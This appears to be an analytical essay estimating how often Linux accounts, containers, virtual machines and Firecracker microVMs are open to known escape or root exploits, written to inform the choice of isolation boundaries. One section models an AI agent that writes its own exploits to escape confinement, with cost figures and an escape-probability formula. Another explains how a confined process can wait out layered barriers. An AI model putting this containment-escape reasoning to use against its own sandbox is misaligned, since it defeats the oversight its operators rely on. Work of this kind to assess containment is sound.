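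A plain Linux account in 2026 had a 15% to 40% chance of being open to a public exploit at a random moment, and a 45% to 80% chance at some point during a month. Careless settings would raise those chances, as would privileged programs outside the kernel, which had at least three root flaws in the first seven months of the year. If all three flaws had usable exploits, the chance at a random moment for an Ubuntu desktop with the relevant software would rise from 27% to about 40%.

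### Is a 14-day window realistic?

An owner who installs fixes promptly can still be exposed while waiting for one to be released. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 365 exploited vulnerabilities, in all kinds of software, whose first recorded fix came after disclosure. The median gap was 13.3 days, and for a quarter of them it was more than 42. Installing the fix and restarting add to that time. However, the 365 exclude every flaw that already had a fix when it was disclosed.

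Organisations as a whole are much slower. According to *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026), they have historically fixed between 6.6% and 27.1% of their open vulnerabilities each month. At a constant rate, that means an average wait of between three months and well over a year. These figures include trivial flaws as well as urgent ones, and a serious kernel flaw should get attention sooner. But if the average wait were three months, the five flaws with the widest reach alone would leave the machine open about 88% of the time.

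### Do exploits arrive independently?

Kernel flaws tend to arrive in clusters. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) notes that the first two big flaws of the year, published eight days apart, both exposed the kernel's in-memory copies of files to attack. Researchers who read about one flaw look for others like it, and DirtyClone and October's ZDI-CAN-33367 are both closely related to Dirty Frag. When several people search the same code, one can also force another to disclose early. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Dirty Frag's embargo was to last until 12 May, and the early leak cost the distributions five days of preparation.

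When exploit releases cluster, the chance of being exposed at a random moment falls, because the periods of exposure overlap and leave longer gaps between clusters. If we put the release dates on a calendar and give each a 14-day window, the five flaws with the widest reach cover 54 of the 221 days, or 24%, while the formula gives 27%. All the releases cover between 58% and 65% of the days, depending on when in July one of them came out, while the formula gives 61%.

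So the formula is reasonably accurate only if it counts each release once, rather than each flaw. Shaffer and Voicu give a starker example of the same mistake. If fifteen flaws in one web framework each have a 2% chance of exploitation, the chance that at least one is exploited is 26% if they are independent, but 2% if either all of them are exploited or none are. The corresponding figures for Linux accounts, 92% and 61%, are closer together because 61% is already much nearer the 100% limit.

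The calendar also shows that exposure varied so much over the year that neither an average nor any single stretch describes it well. From 29 April to 21 July, a machine open to every exploit for 14 days would have had only six safe days. The same machine would have been safe from everything in the list for most of August and from early November on.

### Why not multiply by all kernel CVEs?

Estimating from AI success rates instead gives about 30 times the public rate of root exploits, but it assumes that the flaws tested are typical of all kernel CVEs. Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned at least 21 of 100 known kernel flaws into root exploits, and at the latest count the kernel gets more than 10,000 CVEs a year. Multiplying the two gives some 2,100 root exploits a year, or nearly six a day. With a 14-day window, about 80 of them would be open on every machine at any moment.

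The estimate of six a day is wrong because the 21% comes from a list of memory errors and doesn't apply to all 10,000 CVEs. Alsawaf triaged all 481 kernel CVEs from a three-week period and found only three that looked useful to a local process. At that rate, 10,000 CVEs would yield about 60 a year, or one every six days. The public record has one every five or six days. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody built attacks for his three, but it makes six a day seem very unlikely.

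A broader average doesn't help either. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite Householder and colleagues, who found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVEs, or 4.2%. Applying that rate to the kernel would give more than 400 exploits a year, but it covers every kind of software, and much published exploit code doesn't work. Counting working exploits directly avoids these problems, so the estimate uses r.

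### Containers

A container with a good system-call filter faces the same stream of exploits, but p is smaller. Of the five flaws with the widest reach, only Copy Fail, GhostLock and probably Bad Epoll still work from inside it. According to SecurityWeek, Nebula Security demonstrated the GhostLock escape in Google's kernelCTF programme. Two or three usable exploits in 221 days give a 12–17% chance of failure at a random moment and 33–45% over 30 days. If the owner patches promptly, only Copy Fail and perhaps GhostLock count, and the figures fall to 6–12% and 18–33%.

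A second method, based on Google's security bulletins, gives the same estimate. Google's default filter let through eight of the 22 kernel flaws (36%) that could otherwise have affected a container on its hosts. If half of the 15 releases work on a plain account and 36% of those also work through the filter, the estimated chance of failure is 16% at a random moment and 42% over 30 days. The two methods use some of the same kernel flaws, so they aren't fully independent, but their results could easily have differed.

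Without the filter, a container protects against kernel flaws hardly better than a plain account does. Several exploits also have not been tried from inside a container. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for scientists, warned that SCTPhantom might let a program escape to the host in some configurations. The Hacker News reports that Manizada thought the flaws he found could also allow an escape in theory, but he didn't build one.

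These figures leave out flaws in the container software itself.

### Virtual machines and microVMs

These counts are too small to give a reliable rate. The most exposed hosts, Intel or AMD machines running KVM with nested virtualization, were vulnerable to two of the year's four demonstrated escapes.

Two escapes in 221 days would give a 12% chance of failure at a random moment and 33% over 30 days, again with a 14-day window. If 2025 had no such escapes, the rate becomes two in the 704 days since the start of that year, and the chances fall to 4% and 12%. ESXi has the same chances over the longer period, since one escape route was disclosed in March 2025 and another was demonstrated in May 2026.

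All of these figures are probably too high for a process that relies on public exploits, because the people who found Januscape, Zapscape and the 2026 ESXi flaw released no ready-made escape for real hosts. A process would have needed to rebuild the attack or get it from someone who had it. The figures apply only to a process that is already root in the guest.

The statistical uncertainty is also large. If two events occur in a period, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. The 15 release dates for Linux accounts are compatible with an average between about 8 and 25, a threefold range. For a KVM host with nested virtualization switched off, there were no demonstrated escapes on Intel or AMD, so we can't estimate a sensible rate.

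Firecracker has gone about seven years without a published escape, which puts an upper limit on the rate of published escapes. If they occurred at a steady rate of three or more per seven years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be less than 5%. Below that rate, with a 14-day window, the chance of exposure is less than about 2% at a random moment and less than about 5% over 30 days.

That limit is only as reliable as the search it is based on, and it excludes flaws in KVM, which runs underneath. A microVM on a well-configured host is very likely safer than a full virtual machine with dozens of emulated devices, but we can't tell from the numbers how much safer.

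### An agent that doesn't wait for a public exploit

Everything so far concerns a process that uses other people's exploits. A capable AI agent can do more, which changes the formula in two ways.

An agent that can build an exploit from a fix can attack from the day the fix is published. For Copy Fail, that was 28 days before the public exploit. An Ubuntu 22.04 machine that installed Ubuntu's kernel fix on the day it came out was open to a process with the public exploit for 20 days, and to an agent that could work from the published fix for 48. Such an agent can also use more flaws, because most fixes never get a public exploit. If the three useful flaws that Alsawaf's models found were typical, there would be about one a week. If half of them worked and each stayed open for 14 days, the chance that at least one was usable at a random moment would be 63%. The chance should be higher for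 this agent, because its window should be longer than 14 days.

Patching quickly doesn't stop an agent that finds its own zero-day, because there is no fix to install. GhostLock, for instance, remained through 15 years of updates. Even a flaw that its finder reports can stay open for a while. The Hacker News reported in October that Ubuntu and Red Hat had no fix for a remotely exploitable flaw that Anthropic had already used to get root. Claessens reports that an AI also exploited NFS2ROOT, another remote flaw, in a laboratory after a researcher had found it.

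To include this, let z be the average number of working exploits that an agent would find for itself during its stay. The chance of getting out becomes:

1 − exp(−(r·p·(T + w) + z))

OpenAI's November run cost about $1,280 in model fees for each root exploit on ordinary Linux. If costs scaled down in proportion, an agent with a budget of $1,280 would have z = 1 and a 63% chance of finding at least one exploit on a machine with no public ones. With $5,000, the chance would be 98%. In the restricted setup from Google's contest, where each exploit cost about $58,000, the chance with $5,000 would be about 8%.

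These numbers are rough, because a lone agent has to succeed on the machine it runs on and can't pick the easiest flaws from a huge batch. The price should rise as patches from that run reach people's machines and remove the easiest flaws. But even at ten times the price, $5,000 would give an agent about a one in three chance of succeeding on an ordinary machine.

Nobody has published a similar figure for hypervisors, so for virtual machines and microVMs z is simply unknown.

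### Do two boundaries multiply the protection?

A process in a virtual machine often has to become root in the guest before it can attack the hypervisor. If the two barriers fail independently, multiplying their chances of failure works for a single moment. Over a longer period it is misleading, because a process that has passed the first barrier can stay there and wait for the second to fail.

In an invented example, the guest's user boundary has a 60% chance of failing each month and the hypervisor has a 5% chance. The chance that both fail in the first month is 3%, compared with 5% for the hypervisor alone. Over a year, however, the process is almost certain to become root in the guest, usually in the first month or two. The user boundary therefore delays the process a little but barely lowers its chance of escaping the virtual machine within the year, which is about 44%, compared with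 46% if it had been root from the start.

Deleting the virtual machine after each job restores most of the benefit, because the process loses its progress. This is a good argument for microVMs regardless of how many flaws they contain. Monitoring helps for a similar reason, if somebody notices the first failure and acts on it before the second.

Multiplying the barriers' probabilities of failure also gives the wrong result when the barriers depend on the same code, as a container and the account inside it do, or on the same update, as a host and guest running the same distribution often do. Two layers protect best when they use different code that different people maintain and update on different schedules.

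### What published models add

Shaffer and Voicu use nearly the same mathematics. They convert published predictions of whether anyone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days into a daily rate h, then calculate the probability of exploitation over T days as 1 − exp(−h·T). They reach a very different answer for old flaws, though, estimating from the dates on which CISA listed exploited flaws that the danger falls as a flaw ages. At the steep end of their range, the danger on day 90 is about a tenth of what it was on day 1.

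That makes sense for an owner wondering whether attackers will turn up, since attackers move on to newer targets. It doesn't apply to a determined process that is already on the machine. If the old kernel is still running on day 90, the exploit works as well as it did on day 1, and probably better, because people have had time to improve it. A risk tool built on this approach will underestimate the risk to a neglected server if strangers can run programs on it.

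Cosandal and colleagues question the simple formula's assumption that w stays the same when r rises. In their model, flaws queue for a patching team with limited capacity. If the team can fix ten flaws a week and eight arrive, the average time from arrival to repair is half a week. If arrivals rise to 9.5 a week, that time becomes two weeks. Arrivals have risen by less than a fifth, but each flaw stays open four times as long on average, so the exposure is nearly five times as high.

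This is less of a problem for a single Linux machine, because one kernel update clears the whole queue. It applies more to a distribution such as Ubuntu, which has dozens of kernels to build and test.

In the model, attackers also attract more attackers to each open flaw. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws, and more slowly than the queue clears. In one example, AI speeds up both sides by the same factor and the defenders still lose, because their search for flaws falls behind even though their patching keeps up. This is a theoretical result with chosen parameters, but it is a reason to doubt that faster defence automatically cancels out faster attack.

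### The four boundaries compared

The exposure column gives the chance that a demonstrated exploit is usable at a random moment and the chance that one is usable at some point during a 30-day stay, with a mean window of 14 days. It excludes careless settings and flaws that an agent finds for itself.

| Boundary | Code that has to be right | Demonstrated failures in 2025 and 2026 | Typical conditions | Estimated exposure | Confidence |
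|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux user account | The kernel and every privileged program within reach | 38 to 42 kernel flaws since 29 April 2026, and others in programs such as sudo | Often none, sometimes user namespaces or a rarely used module | 15–40%, then 45–80% | Moderate |
| Container with a system-call filter | The parts of the host's kernel that the filter leaves open, and the container software | At least Copy Fail, GhostLock and a 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's container software | A flaw in a feature that ordinary programs need, or permission to start containers | 6–17%, then 18–45% | Low to moderate |
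| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and its emulated devices | Three KVM escapes in 2026, and ESXi escapes in 2025 and 2026 | Usually root in the guest, and for two of the KVM flaws nested virtualization | At most 4–12%, then 12–33%, on the hosts affected | Low |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | A small monitor, KVM and parts of the host's kernel | None through Firecracker's own code | Root in the guest and an unusual setting, for the one serious flaw of 2026 | Under 2%, then under 5%, not counting KVM flaws | Very low |
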